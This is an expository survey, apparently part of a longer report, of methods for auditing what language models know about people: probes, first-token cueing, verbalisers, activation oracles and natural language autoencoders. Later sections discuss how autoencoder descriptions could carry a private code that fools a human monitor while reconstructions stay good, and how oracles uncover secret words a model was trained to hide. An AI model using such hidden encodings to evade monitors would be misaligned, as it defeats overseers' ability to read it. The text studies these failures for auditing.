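A probe's accuracy on its own training examples is nearly worthless as evidence. With 4,096 weights, it can split almost any 4,000 activations into any two groups, even random ones. Researchers therefore test a probe on facts it has not seen, and they have to make sure that the training and test facts don't overlap. Gekhman and colleagues removed every training question that also appeared in the test set. For marriages, they also made sure that no one named in a training question was the answer to a test question, or the reverse, because both questions would then be about the same marriage.

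In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a further check, the control task. The researcher keeps the activations but replaces the labels with arbitrary ones, for instance by giving each surname a random label and using it wherever that surname occurs. The model cannot have represented these labels, so a probe that does nearly as well on the control task as on the real one probably succeeds by memorising. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, ran two related tests on probes that predict how badly a model will guess the next token. Probes with shuffled labels and probes with random, untrained weights both scored close to zero. Another safeguard is to give the probe fewer inputs. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compressed activations from 2,048 numbers to 16 before training.

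These checks do not catch a probe that relies on cues in the text. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had models write the conclusions of logical arguments and trained probes to predict which conclusions were correct. They also trained a simple classifier on ten features of the written answer, such as its length and format. For a model with four billion parameters, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.947 and the probe 0.818. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct example scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Many of the wrong answers were fragments or half-finished conclusions, which a reader could recognise from the text alone.

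Some candidate attributes are plausible whoever the person is. In a separate experiment, Villuri and colleagues had a probe judge whether a conclusion followed from its premises. When they removed the premises, the probe's AUC fell only from 0.962 to 0.817, which means that much of its success came from the conclusions alone. The equivalent control for attributes of a person is to swap the name, as when questioning a model.

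A probe may also pick up how hard a question is for any model. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, in *Masked by Consensus*, trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either that model's activations or another model's. On standard evaluations, the model's own activations gave no advantage. They suspect this is because models tend to get the same questions right. It would therefore make sense to repeat a test with a second model's activations and give most weight to questions on which the two models disagree.

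A probe that passes all these checks on authors and record labels may still fail on a new kind of attribute, such as lawsuits. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, found that probes for truthfulness generalise between tasks that need the same skill, but not to all tasks. Servedio (2025) adds that many probe studies use synthetic statements, which limits what they show about text that a model writes itself. The auditor can find out whether a probe works for lawsuits only by testing it on lawsuits that the model clearly knows about.

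### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

A classifier that labels single statements can succeed by detecting when a model is unsure, and being unsure about a wrong answer is not the same as knowing the right one. Gekhman and colleagues therefore measure knowledge by comparing answers to the same question. They collect correct answers, including different wordings of the same one, and plausible wrong answers. They pair every correct answer with every wrong one and compute

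*K* = (number of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (number of pairs).

If every correct answer outranks every wrong one, *K* is 1. The formula works with any score, so it can be used to compare a probe directly with scores computed from the model's outputs. One such score is the probability that the model would generate the answer when asked the question. Another is an answer-verification score, which is the probability that the model's next token is "True" when the prompt gives the question and a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is correct.

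One question put to Gemma 2 9B was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" Volvo Buses makes a bus called the B58, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

| Answer | Correct | Answer probability | Verification score | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
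| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| ***K*** | | **0.375** | **0.625** | **1.0** |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. By answer probability, "Volvo" outranks every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" comes last, so *K* is 3/8. By verification score, "Volvo Buses" outranks three wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", which does not count, while "Volvo" outranks two, so *K* is 5/8. The probe ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones, so *K* is 1.

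A perfect *K* shows that the probe put these candidates in the right order, but not that it could confirm an attribute with nothing to compare it with. An auditor who accepted only answers that scored above 0.5 would have rejected both correct ones, and "Volvo" scored barely higher than "BMW Group".

### Hidden knowledge in three open models

Gekhman and colleagues define a model as having hidden knowledge of a set of facts if a score computed from its internals gives a higher average *K* than every score computed from its outputs, by more than chance would explain. They looked for it in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, with questions on four relations: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label and a book's author. They chose these relations because each has a single answer that is hard to guess, whereas a model can often guess an occupation. A separate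 model judged which of the sampled answers were correct. They tested answer probability, a length-corrected version of it, and the verification score.

The probe had the highest average *K* for every model and every relation. Its lead over the best output score averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. These are relative gaps, so a rise in *K* from 0.50 to 0.70 would be a 40% gap. The best output score was always the verification score, which suggests that a model can often verify an answer it is unlikely to generate. In 7.2% of questions, the probe's top-ranked answer was a reference answer that the model had never generated and had given a probability below 1%.

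These results depend on the right answers that the researchers added by hand for 64% of the questions. Another experiment shows how much this helped. They used several methods to pick one answer to each question and averaged the accuracy over the three models.

| Method of picking an answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model's default answer, taking the likeliest token at each step | 21.2% |
| Most probable of the sampled answers | 22.3% |
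| Sampled answer with the highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, with the right answer added if missing | 32.0% |
| Perfect choice among the sampled answers | 44.3% |

When the probe chose from the model's own answers, it beat answer probability by only 1.4 percentage points. Adding correct answers that set lacked gained another 8.3 points. The probe also missed nearly half of the correct answers the models sampled, although some of those may have been lucky guesses.

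A large gap in *K* did not reliably indicate a large practical benefit. Gemma had the largest gap, but choosing by probe score raised its accuracy only from 22.7% to 23.7%, and adding the right answers raised it to 27.6%. Llama had the smallest gap, and its accuracy rose from 22.1% to 25.4%, and to 34.5% with the right answers added.

The hand-added answers may also have had an unfair advantage. In the probe's training data, every correct answer matched the database's wording exactly, while the wrong ones came from a sampling setting that tends to produce odder text. A probe could therefore learn to favour tidy, database-like names. The three output scores don't test for this, but a classifier given only the text of the answers would.

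A probe seems most useful when someone can supply the candidates. For example, a woman making a data protection request knows her employer and former addresses, and a probe could rank each of them against false alternatives. But she could not use it to check for an accusation she has never heard, because she would not know to include it.

### Signal that is already in the output

Whether knowledge counts as hidden also depends on which output scores the researchers try. Villuri and colleagues measured how much of a probe's success they could match by reading the output more carefully. They gave models premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single edit that usually reversed its meaning.

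Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A probe that had trained on other logical structures reached an AUC of 0.964 on the same cases. It would be easy to conclude that the model had worked out the answers and that only its activations revealed them. But Villuri and colleagues also computed the margin between the scores that the model gave its two possible answers:

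margin = logit(YES) − logit(NO).

The model answers YES whenever the margin is above zero. Suppose the margin is 5 for a valid conclusion and 3 for an invalid one. The model answers YES to both, even though the valid conclusion has the higher margin, and moving the threshold from 0 to 4 would make both answers correct. Qwen3-0.6B's margins were positive in every case, but their AUC was 0.887, and a single fitted threshold raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. The probe added only 0.076 to the margin's AUC for this model, and 0.008 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model.

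Villuri and colleagues use this comparison to distinguish three reasons why a model's answers may be uninformative:

| Case | Output margin | Probe | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Ranks well | Ranks well | Move the threshold |
| Concealed | Near chance | Ranks well | Read the activations |
| Absent | Near chance | Near chance | None |

"Concealed" here means only that the output does not reveal the answer, whether or not developers trained the model to hide it. Qwen3-0.6B was mostly miscalibrated, with a small concealed remainder. On another task, it had to judge where an ant would end up after a series of moves on a grid. When the paths were long, the margin's AUC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581, so neither revealed much. When the paths were short, the AUCs were 0.587 and 0.704, so the activations revealed more than the output.

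These tasks involved logic and navigation instead of facts about entities, and the largest model had eight billion parameters. Miscalibration also can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because *K* depends only on the order of the scores for one question, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change that order. Their comparison already included a verification score, which is close to Villuri and colleagues' margin, and the probe still did better. The logic results are a bigger problem for studies that compare a probe with a model's yes-or-no answers, because those answers can discard almost all the information in the output.

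Verification scores are better read from the model's probabilities than from its generated text. The eight-billion-parameter model failed to write either YES or NO in 113 of its 1,200 responses, and its accuracy was 84.8% when Villuri and colleagues scored the text but 94.2% when they used the margin with a fitted threshold. Putting four worked examples in the prompt improved the smallest model about as much as fitting a threshold did. The two possible answers should also be meaningful words. When they were arbitrary letters, the four-billion-parameter model's margins ranked the cases almost perfectly backwards under one arrangement, with an AUC of 0.03.

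### What activations add to a strong baseline

An auditor can combine many kinds of evidence from a model's output. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built a combined baseline for spotting errors in answers about cybersecurity. It used the answer itself, its length and format, the text of the response, the wording of the question, and signals such as token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers. They then measured how much adding a probe's score changed the AUC.

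| Task | Model | Baseline | Probe alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling identifiers | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
| Recalling identifiers | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 |
| Multiple choice | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 |

The probe was most accurate, but added least to the baseline, when a model had to give the catalogue identifier of an attack technique or software weakness from its description. An answer counted as an error if it included an identifier that did not exist. Because the same identifiers could appear in training and test examples, the baseline could learn from the labels which ones were real. For Qwen, a baseline using only the identifier reached an AUC of 0.983. That score reflects what the baseline learned about the catalogue rather than a more thorough reading of the model's beliefs.

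The probe made a modest but clear contribution in the multiple-choice results, which are more relevant to an audit. Its gain for Llama fell from 0.060 to 0.039 when Li and colleagues added the full text of the model's response to the baseline. A weaker baseline would have overstated what the activations contribute, because some of that information was already in the text.

How much a model's activations add to what the question alone can predict also varies between models. Kazei trained probes on the activation at the end of a question, before the model began its answer, to predict whether that answer would be correct. The baselines were classifiers that used only the question, including its wording, its topic and the years it mentioned. For Qwen3-1.7B, on 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema, the probe beat the best baseline by at most about three percentage points, which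 was within the noise. For Llama 3.2 3B, the probe's lead was 21 to 25 points on two public sets of questions. Llama's lead was 5.7 times Qwen's on one set and 2.2 times Qwen's on the other.

Model size does not seem to explain the difference, since switching to a four-billion-parameter Qwen model changed the lead by less than two points. Kazei notes that Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, and that reports on the other models don't describe similar training. That training may have made the model's activations more informative about what it has learned, though the comparison can't establish this.

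Carmichael obtained a very different result for the Llama family. Carmichael's probes predicted how badly a model would guess each token of Wikipedia text, but much of what they detected was the model's confidence in its top choice. Controlling for confidence removed 60% of the probes' correlation with the error, averaged over 14 models, and little correlation remained in Llama models with three and eight billion parameters. Kazei and Carmichael predicted different things and used different baselines, so their results do not contradict each other, but the difference is a good reason to test a probe on the particular model and attribute under audit. Where some signal remained, a probe set to flag 20% of answers caught about one in eight of the confident errors that output probabilities missed.

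### Supplying the first token

Behaviour alone can also show that a model recognises answers it fails to produce. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested 16 open models, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, on factual questions. Their method, first-token cueing, starts a model's reply with the first token of the right answer and lets the model continue. On questions whose answers had at least two tokens, cueing corrected between a fifth and a half of a model's errors. Larger models made fewer errors, but cueing corrected a similar share of them. Starting the reply with a random token lowered accuracy.

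The right first token may also help a model guess an answer it hasn't learned. For example, given "P" as the start of the city that hosted the 1900 Olympics, it may produce Paris. To control for this, Sok and colleagues compared the right first token with the first token of a wrong answer of the same type, such as London, to which the model assigned about the same probability. They paired the questions so that each first token was right for one question and wrong for the other, which cancelled out the effects of the token itself.

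Supplying the start of either the right answer or a matched wrong one usually changed the model's answer. But all four models in this experiment continued more confidently from the right start in 60–67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The models therefore had some information about the answer beyond what the token supplied, though too little for a reliable verdict on any one candidate. LMP2 also supplies the start of the right answer, so a matched wrong start would be a useful addition to it.

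An auditor who doesn't know the answer could try every possible first character. For Llama 3.1 8B, Sok and colleagues tried 36 first characters and used the model's own scores to choose among the completions. The completions included a correct answer for two-thirds of the questions. But accuracy improved only about as much as it did with beam search, a standard method that keeps several partial answers in play, because the model was usually more confident in the start it would have chosen anyway. Trying every character therefore seems to be a good way to generate candidates, but the model's scores seem to be a poor way to choose among them. A probe might choose better, but Sok and colleagues did not read activations, so this remains untested.

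With reasoning, the models recalled most of the same facts without a cue. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote out its reasoning before answering, at least one of 16 attempts was right for 77% of the errors that cueing had corrected. In the Gemma 3 models, 16 attempts without reasoning did much worse than cueing, but 16 attempts with reasoning did slightly better than cueing in all but the smallest model. Gekhman and colleagues' prompts told the models to return only the answer, so some of the answers that never appeared in their 1,000 samples might have appeared after a few sentences of reasoning.

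### Recall in frontier models

Calderon and colleagues make a similar argument about much larger models. They distinguish recall (retrieving a fact without a cue) from recognition (picking it out from alternatives). A probe that ranks candidates tests recognition. They suggest that when a fact seems accessible only through a model's internals, the model may recall it in some contexts but not others, so the right prompt would bring it out.

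Calderon and colleagues found that, in models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts it had not encoded. They infer that reasoning mainly helps a model find what it has stored, because none of the questions required several steps to answer. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro still failed to recall 11–12% of the facts.

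Reasoning helped most with obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth. It directly recalled 63.3% of the encoded obscure facts and 84.6% of the encoded popular ones. Reasoning raised these rates by 20 and 11 percentage points. Most private individuals are probably less well documented than even the least-viewed Wikipedia subjects, so the gap between encoding and recall could be wider for them.

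An audit that compares a probe only with the model's direct answers will therefore exaggerate the benefit of reading activations. It is unknown how much a probe would add to careful questioning of a frontier model. The largest model probed by Gekhman et al., Villuri et al., Li et al. or Kazei had nine billion parameters, and outsiders cannot read the activations of GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro.

An auditor may also be unable to write the prompt that would best bring out a fact. Calderon and colleagues used Wikipedia passages averaging 116 words to bring out encoded facts. For the builder's lawsuit, the equivalent would be the opening of a newspaper report about the case, and an auditor who had that report would already know about the lawsuit.

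## Having a second model describe the activation

Probes and test sentences can score an attribute only after somebody has proposed it. A verbaliser could suggest attributes to test. It is a language model that takes another model's activation as input and describes it or answers questions about it. An auditor might run the target (the model under audit) on a sentence containing the builder's name, pass the activation at his name to a verbaliser, and ask what disputes he has been in. If the activation reflects the lawsuit, the verbaliser's answer may mention it even if nobody had thought to test for it. But the answer may instead come from the verbaliser's own associations with the name.

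### Patchscopes and LatentQA

Ghandeharioun and colleagues published one of the simplest designs, Patchscopes, in 2024. The auditor runs the target on a text and saves the activation at one token, usually the last. The auditor then runs a verbaliser on a second prompt, such as "The country of origin for x", and replaces the activation at "x" with the saved one. The verbaliser completes the sentence as though it had just processed the entity's name there. A copy of the target can do this without further training, because it represents entities in the same way. The auditor must also choose which layer of the verbaliser receives the activation. Researchers often try every layer, which gives the method many chances to produce the right answer.

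LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced the same year, trains the verbaliser to answer questions about activations. The researchers run the target model on conversations in which a chatbot follows an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate. They take the activations at every token from a middle layer and insert them into a copy of the model, along with a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" They then adjust the copy's weights until it gives the right answer, which they can work out from the instruction. This training requires known answers, so the researchers used a narrow set of questions about chatbots' instructions. An auditor who asks LatentQA about a person's employer is relying on the training to generalise to questions about named entities.

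### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a LatentQA verbaliser with more varied training. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) used about a million training examples. About 64,000 were LatentQA questions, and another 336,000 were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as "Is this statement true?" In the remaining 600,000, the oracle predicted the words that came before or after the activation. This prediction task can use any text, because the text itself supplies the answer.

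Karvonen and colleagues insert an activation *v* by adding it to the oracle's own activation *h* at a placeholder token:

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. If *h* has a length of 10 and *v* a length of 200, the formula shrinks *v* to a length of 10 before adding it. Activations from different layers can differ greatly in length, and this puts them all on the same scale. The auditor can then ask any question in plain language. The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four auditing tasks, among them finding a word that a model was trained to keep secret.

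An auditor still has to decide what to ask an oracle. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and employs several of the researchers, says in its summary of the work that oracles are "not exhaustive" and will miss answers to questions that nobody knows to ask. An auditor could ask a broad question such as "What is this person known for?", but oracles are prone to vague answers. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) partly blame the LatentQA data. They think its questions often ask for details that the activations don't contain, which would teach an oracle to guess. They wrote new questions about what a model was going to say next in its own reasoning, and oracles trained on these gave more specific answers. Combined with other changes, such as supplying activations from five layers at once, the new questions raised the oracles' benchmark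 score from 0.244 to 0.435, where zero is chance.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation without any question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two models that both start as copies of the target. The verbaliser takes in a single activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activation. Training minimises

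loss = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²,

where *h* is the activation, *z* is the verbaliser's description and *R*(*z*) is the vector that the reconstructor produces from it. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − loss / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²),

where *h̄* is the average activation. Suppose that guessing the average activation every time gives a mean squared error of 0.5, and the reconstructor's is 0.15. The variance explained is then 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

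Training has two stages:

1. In the warm-up, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text that break off partway and summarises what a model would need to keep track of at that point. The researchers train the verbaliser to produce each summary from the corresponding activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This explains 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance.
2. In the main stage, the verbaliser writes descriptions of new activations and the reconstructor turns them back into vectors. Training makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that lead to a small error, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the error further. The finished autoencoders explain 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance.

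Nothing in the loss requires readable text. Without the warm-up, some early runs degenerated into garbled descriptions even as the reconstruction improved.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an unprompted description is stronger evidence than an answer to a question. If an auditor asks an oracle whether a model links the builder to a lawsuit, the question suggests an answer that the oracle could guess. An autoencoder isn't asked a question, so it doesn't get that hint before mentioning a lawsuit. Autoencoders use a lot of compute, since each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe, but an audit of one person needs only the few activations at the name.

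### Answering from the text alone

Early evaluations of Patchscopes and LatentQA asked the verbaliser to complete triples, for instance by naming a country's currency from the activations for a sentence about that country. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li and colleagues object that the verbaliser may already know the currency. They gave an ordinary copy of the model the sentence and the same question, with no activations. Across six relations, this text-only baseline averaged 64% accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B, the same as LatentQA, while Patchscopes averaged 38%. For Ministral 8B, the baseline scored 68%, LatentQA 61% and Patchscopes 27%. LatentQA did beat the baseline on some relations, such as naming athletes' sports, where it scored 84% with Llama and the baseline scored 76%.

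The verbalisers never received the sentence, so they must have got some information from the activations. Li and colleagues tested whether they needed more than the sentence itself by training another model to reconstruct the target's input from its activations. Given the activations for every token, this model reproduced the sentences almost word for word, and a plain model that answered from these reconstructions again averaged 64%. Given only a single activation, the reconstruction model was less accurate. For example, it turned "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

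A verbaliser can therefore pass these tests by recovering the entity's name and answering from its own memory, a shortcut researchers call text inversion. The tests can't rule this out, so a high score isn't evidence that the verbaliser reports what the target model believes.

### Training invented people into the target

Li and colleagues then gave the target knowledge that the verbaliser lacked. They trained a target on each of the three versions of PersonaQA, their dataset of invented personas, using 500 biographies and interviews for each of 72 people. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket in the original version, but comes from France and likes skiing in the shuffled one. In the fantasy version, Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and likes a sport called Zephyrball. The target processed "My name is" followed by the person's name, and the verbaliser had to supply one of that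 person's attributes. The table gives the results for two attributes when both models were versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Version | Attribute | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Country | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Original | Sport | 22% | 40% | 29% |
| Shuffled | Country | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Shuffled | Sport | 3% | 24% | 8% |
| Fantasy | Country | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fantasy | Sport | 0% | 0% | 0% |

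LatentQA's score fell from 72% to 3% once the names no longer hinted at the answers, and to zero with invented countries, so the 72% alone would have been misleading. The target model had learned the fantasy attributes. When Li and colleagues prompted it directly, it gave the right country 86% of the time and the right sport 68%.

Patchscopes kept some of its accuracy on shuffled sports, scoring 24%, but it had 32 attempts at each question, one for every layer of the verbaliser. The text-only model scored 19% when it also had 32 attempts, so most of Patchscopes' score probably came from lucky guesses among a few popular sports.

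The zeros in the fantasy version are weaker evidence against verbalisers than they seem, because answering "Veloria" requires a verbaliser to produce a word it has never encountered. It could fail to do that even if it recognised that the activation represented some country. The shuffled version is a fairer test because its answers are ordinary words.

Li and colleagues also compared LatentQA's answers for the shuffled target with the original attributes, and 94% of the country answers matched. The target had learned that Mohammad Aziz was French, but the verbaliser kept answering Pakistan, the country his name suggests. This doesn't quite prove that the answers came from the verbaliser rather than the target's activations, because the target started as an ordinary Llama model and its activations may still have linked the name to Pakistan. In that case, the verbaliser would have reported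 a real association but missed the one the target uses in its answers.

### A verbaliser that knows more than the target

The next experiments addressed both the verbaliser's vocabulary and the source of its answers. Li and colleagues made a larger set of 200 fantasy people, with at most ten possible values for each attribute. They trained the target on all 200 people. They trained the verbaliser on 160, so that it had seen words such as "Veloria", and tested it on the other 40. They also trained a linear probe on the target's activations for the 160 people and tested it on the same 40. They then paired the trained verbaliser with a target that had not been trained on any of these people.

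| Attribute | Target, asked directly | Linear probe | Patchscopes | LatentQA | LatentQA, target never trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 20% | 18% | 18% | 20% | 12% |
| Food | 91% | 38% | 35% | 25% | 45% |
| Drink | 78% | 30% | 33% | 33% | 28% |
| Music genre | 79% | 20% | 47% | 23% | 23% |
| Sport | 97% | 25% | 34% | 15% | 26% |
| Board game | 79% | 20% | 43% | 28% | 28% |

The last column is the strongest evidence in the study. Its target had no information about these people, so a verbaliser that relied only on the target's information would have had nothing to report. LatentQA still averaged 27%, slightly more than the 24% it averaged with a target that had the information. Some of these answers will have been lucky guesses, since choosing at random from ten values is right 10% of the time, but the rest most likely came from what the verbaliser had learned in its own training.

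The probe has no prior knowledge of the people, so it is a useful check on whether the activations contained the attributes. It scored 18–38%, above the 10% expected by chance, though not always by a convincing margin. With 40 test people, 18% is seven correct answers, and guessing would get about four. The probe was also far less accurate than asking the target directly, except on country, which the target had barely learned.

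The probe may have scored low because it had only about 16 people per value to learn from, which is few for an activation of 4,096 numbers. Another possible reason is that the target adds an attribute only after the text specifies a relation, which "My name is" followed by a name does not do. In that case, a verbaliser that reads the same activations would fail however well it was trained.

### What this means for an audit of a person

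In most audits, the verbaliser would be a modified copy of the target, so the two models would share most of their knowledge. If the verbaliser recovers the name Jane Doe from an activation and answers from its own knowledge, its answer will often match what the target believes. But the auditor has then only questioned a copy of the target, and could have asked the target directly.

The method becomes misleading when the two models differ. A company may have fine-tuned the target on new documents after the verbaliser was made, or the verbaliser's training may have changed its associations. An auditor might then report that the target links a builder to fraud when only the verbaliser does. Using a verbaliser from another model family doesn't solve this. Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, and Ministral's accuracy on the six standard relations ranged from 0% to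 20%, compared with 41–84% for a Llama verbaliser.

Even a verbaliser that reads the activation correctly can add its own inferences and report them as the model's. In an example from Anthropic, a model represents several details about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish, which the verbaliser might draw itself. Similarly, an activation for a name might reflect that someone is a nurse and lives in Stuttgart, and the verbaliser might add that she works at a hospital there.

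The obvious control is to repeat each question with activations from a model that lacks the knowledge, as in the last column of the table. If the belief came from the company's fine-tuning, the auditor can use the earlier version of the model. For beliefs from the original training, there is usually no such version, so the auditor would have to rely on control names that suggest the same background.

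### Activation oracles on invented people

Karvonen and colleagues ran their own version of the shuffled test, with 100 invented people. They trained each oracle on activations from the original model, then applied it to a copy trained on biographies of these people. The oracle was not trained on the biographies, so it could learn the shuffled attributes only from the activations. The untrained verbaliser, which amounts to Patchscopes, got about 5% right. Oracles for three open models, including Llama 3.3 70B, got about 14%. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35%, although the extra training tasks made no clear difference there.

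These results count against the idea that verbalisers only report their own knowledge. But the open targets answered more than 80% of the same questions when asked directly, so the oracles recovered roughly a sixth of what direct questioning did.

Karvonen and colleagues reply that the activations may not contain much more. The targets' accuracy dropped to about 55% on yes-or-no questions, where chance is 50%, which suggests that fine-tuning left them with fragile knowledge. They also point to the low scores of Li and colleagues' probe. Both points help explain why the oracles did badly, but an auditor would still have learned far more by asking the target. The one exception was the yes-or-no questions for the Llama and Qwen models, on which the oracle did better than the target. The oracle found knowledge in the activations that the target's yes-or-no answers didn't show, though an open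 question would have brought out most of it.

Oracles also answer whether or not they have good grounds to, and they give no measure of confidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compares five ways to estimate confidence, using four oracles of 8 to 27 billion parameters. Listing the possible answers in advance and having the oracle score each one gave the highest accuracy for every oracle and separated right answers from wrong ones most clearly. But the oracle then only ranks candidates, like a probe, and no longer gives the open-ended answers that made it attractive.

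An oracle's yes-or-no answers need as much care as any other model's. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles built on Qwen models often answer "No" whatever the question. On one task, an oracle's written answers were right 50% of the time, but the margin between its scores for "Yes" and "No" predicted the correct answer with an AUC of 0.83.

An oracle's failure to mention a concept is weak evidence that the activation lacks it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, and distinguishes between concepts that can be decoded from an activation and concepts that the oracle mentions.

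### What reconstruction training changes

Training on reconstruction pushes an autoencoder's descriptions to stay close to the activation, because a description that would fit any builder doesn't help to reproduce the vector for this one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions became more informative over the course of training, as measured by all five of their evaluations. But they acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five, so these results don't resolve Li and colleagues' objection.

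*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) includes the text-only baseline in its tests. Qwen3-8B judged the age group of a blogger, the period of a book or the native language of an essayist, either from the text or from an autoencoder's descriptions of its activations. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question. This is some of the best evidence that a verbaliser can reveal what the same model fails to report when asked. The advantage may shrink in stronger models, since Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same attributes much better from the text alone. The tests also concern properties that a model works out from a long passage, rather than facts it has stored about a name.

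One of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' case studies comes closer to testing whether the method recovers stored facts. The target model had learned about an invented Oxford study of flaws in AI training from synthetic documents. The autoencoder's descriptions sometimes named the study, even for unrelated prompts, although the autoencoder's own training text never mentioned it. However, its verbaliser started as a copy of the target, so it began with what Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call "implicit knowledge" of the documents. A much stricter test would be a version of PersonaQA in which the autoencoder starts from a copy of the model made before it learned about the people.

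A good reconstruction score can't show that a description is true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves this with a relabelling argument. Suppose a verbaliser writes "Lyon" whenever the activation represents Paris and "Paris" whenever it represents Lyon, and the reconstructor has learned to swap them back. The reconstruction is as good as before, because the score depends on whether the two models agree on a code, but an auditor who reads the words as ordinary English will get both cities wrong.

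Private codes of this kind don't seem to be the main problem in practice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French, and the variance explained fell only slightly. Denamganaï replaced the reconstructor for a Qwen model with one that had never trained alongside the verbaliser, and the replacement identified true accounts at least as well. The autoencoder for a Gemma model did show some sign of a private code.

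In Denamganaï's results, the descriptions' larger weakness is that they lack detail. For each of about 95 conversations per model, a generator wrote a short true account and several false ones that changed one or two claims. A language model then ranked the accounts using only the autoencoder's description. Denamganaï scored the rankings on a scale where 0% is the result with descriptions from the wrong conversations and 100% is a perfect ranking. The descriptions scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B, compared with 92–100% for the full transcript. An activation oracle's answers scored 19% and the logit lens at most 7%. The descriptions were much better for identifying which conversation an activation came from, scoring 58% to 74% for Qwen.

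If the same holds for people, a description might show that a name is connected with construction and courts without showing whether the builder sued or was sued. Denamganaï suggests that descriptions can miss such distinctions because training compares each reconstruction only with the true activation, not with close alternatives, and so doesn't directly reward descriptions for ruling out accounts that are almost right.

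More training may not help with rare attributes. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, scores on every evaluation improved over the first 100 rounds of training. After that, some kept improving, but others declined even as the reconstruction got better. They suggest that longer training can crowd out information that matters to an auditor but contributes little to the reconstruction. A sparse autoencoder's list of features leaves out the builder's lawsuit for the same reason. Even a finished autoencoder leaves 20–40% of the variance unexplained, and a detail about one obscure person could easily be in that part.

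### How often autoencoders confabulate

A verbaliser confabulates when it makes a plausible statement that the activation does not support. Confabulations are hard to count directly because nobody knows everything an activation contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked claims about the input text, which anyone can verify. They ran the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary documents, then used Claude Haiku 4.5 to split each description into claims and compare them with the document.

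False claims were common, and their rate stayed roughly constant throughout training. Claims about the general theme, such as that a text was about records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, were right more often than claims about particular names or quotations. Most false claims were still related to the subject. Another evaluation, which Denamganaï cites, found that nearly every description contained at least one claim that the context contradicted.

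This pattern is a poor fit for an audit, where the theme is usually obvious and the details matter. The reliable claims would often be ones the auditor could have guessed, such as that an activation for a builder concerns the building trade. Details like the employer, the date or the name of the other party would be the least reliable.

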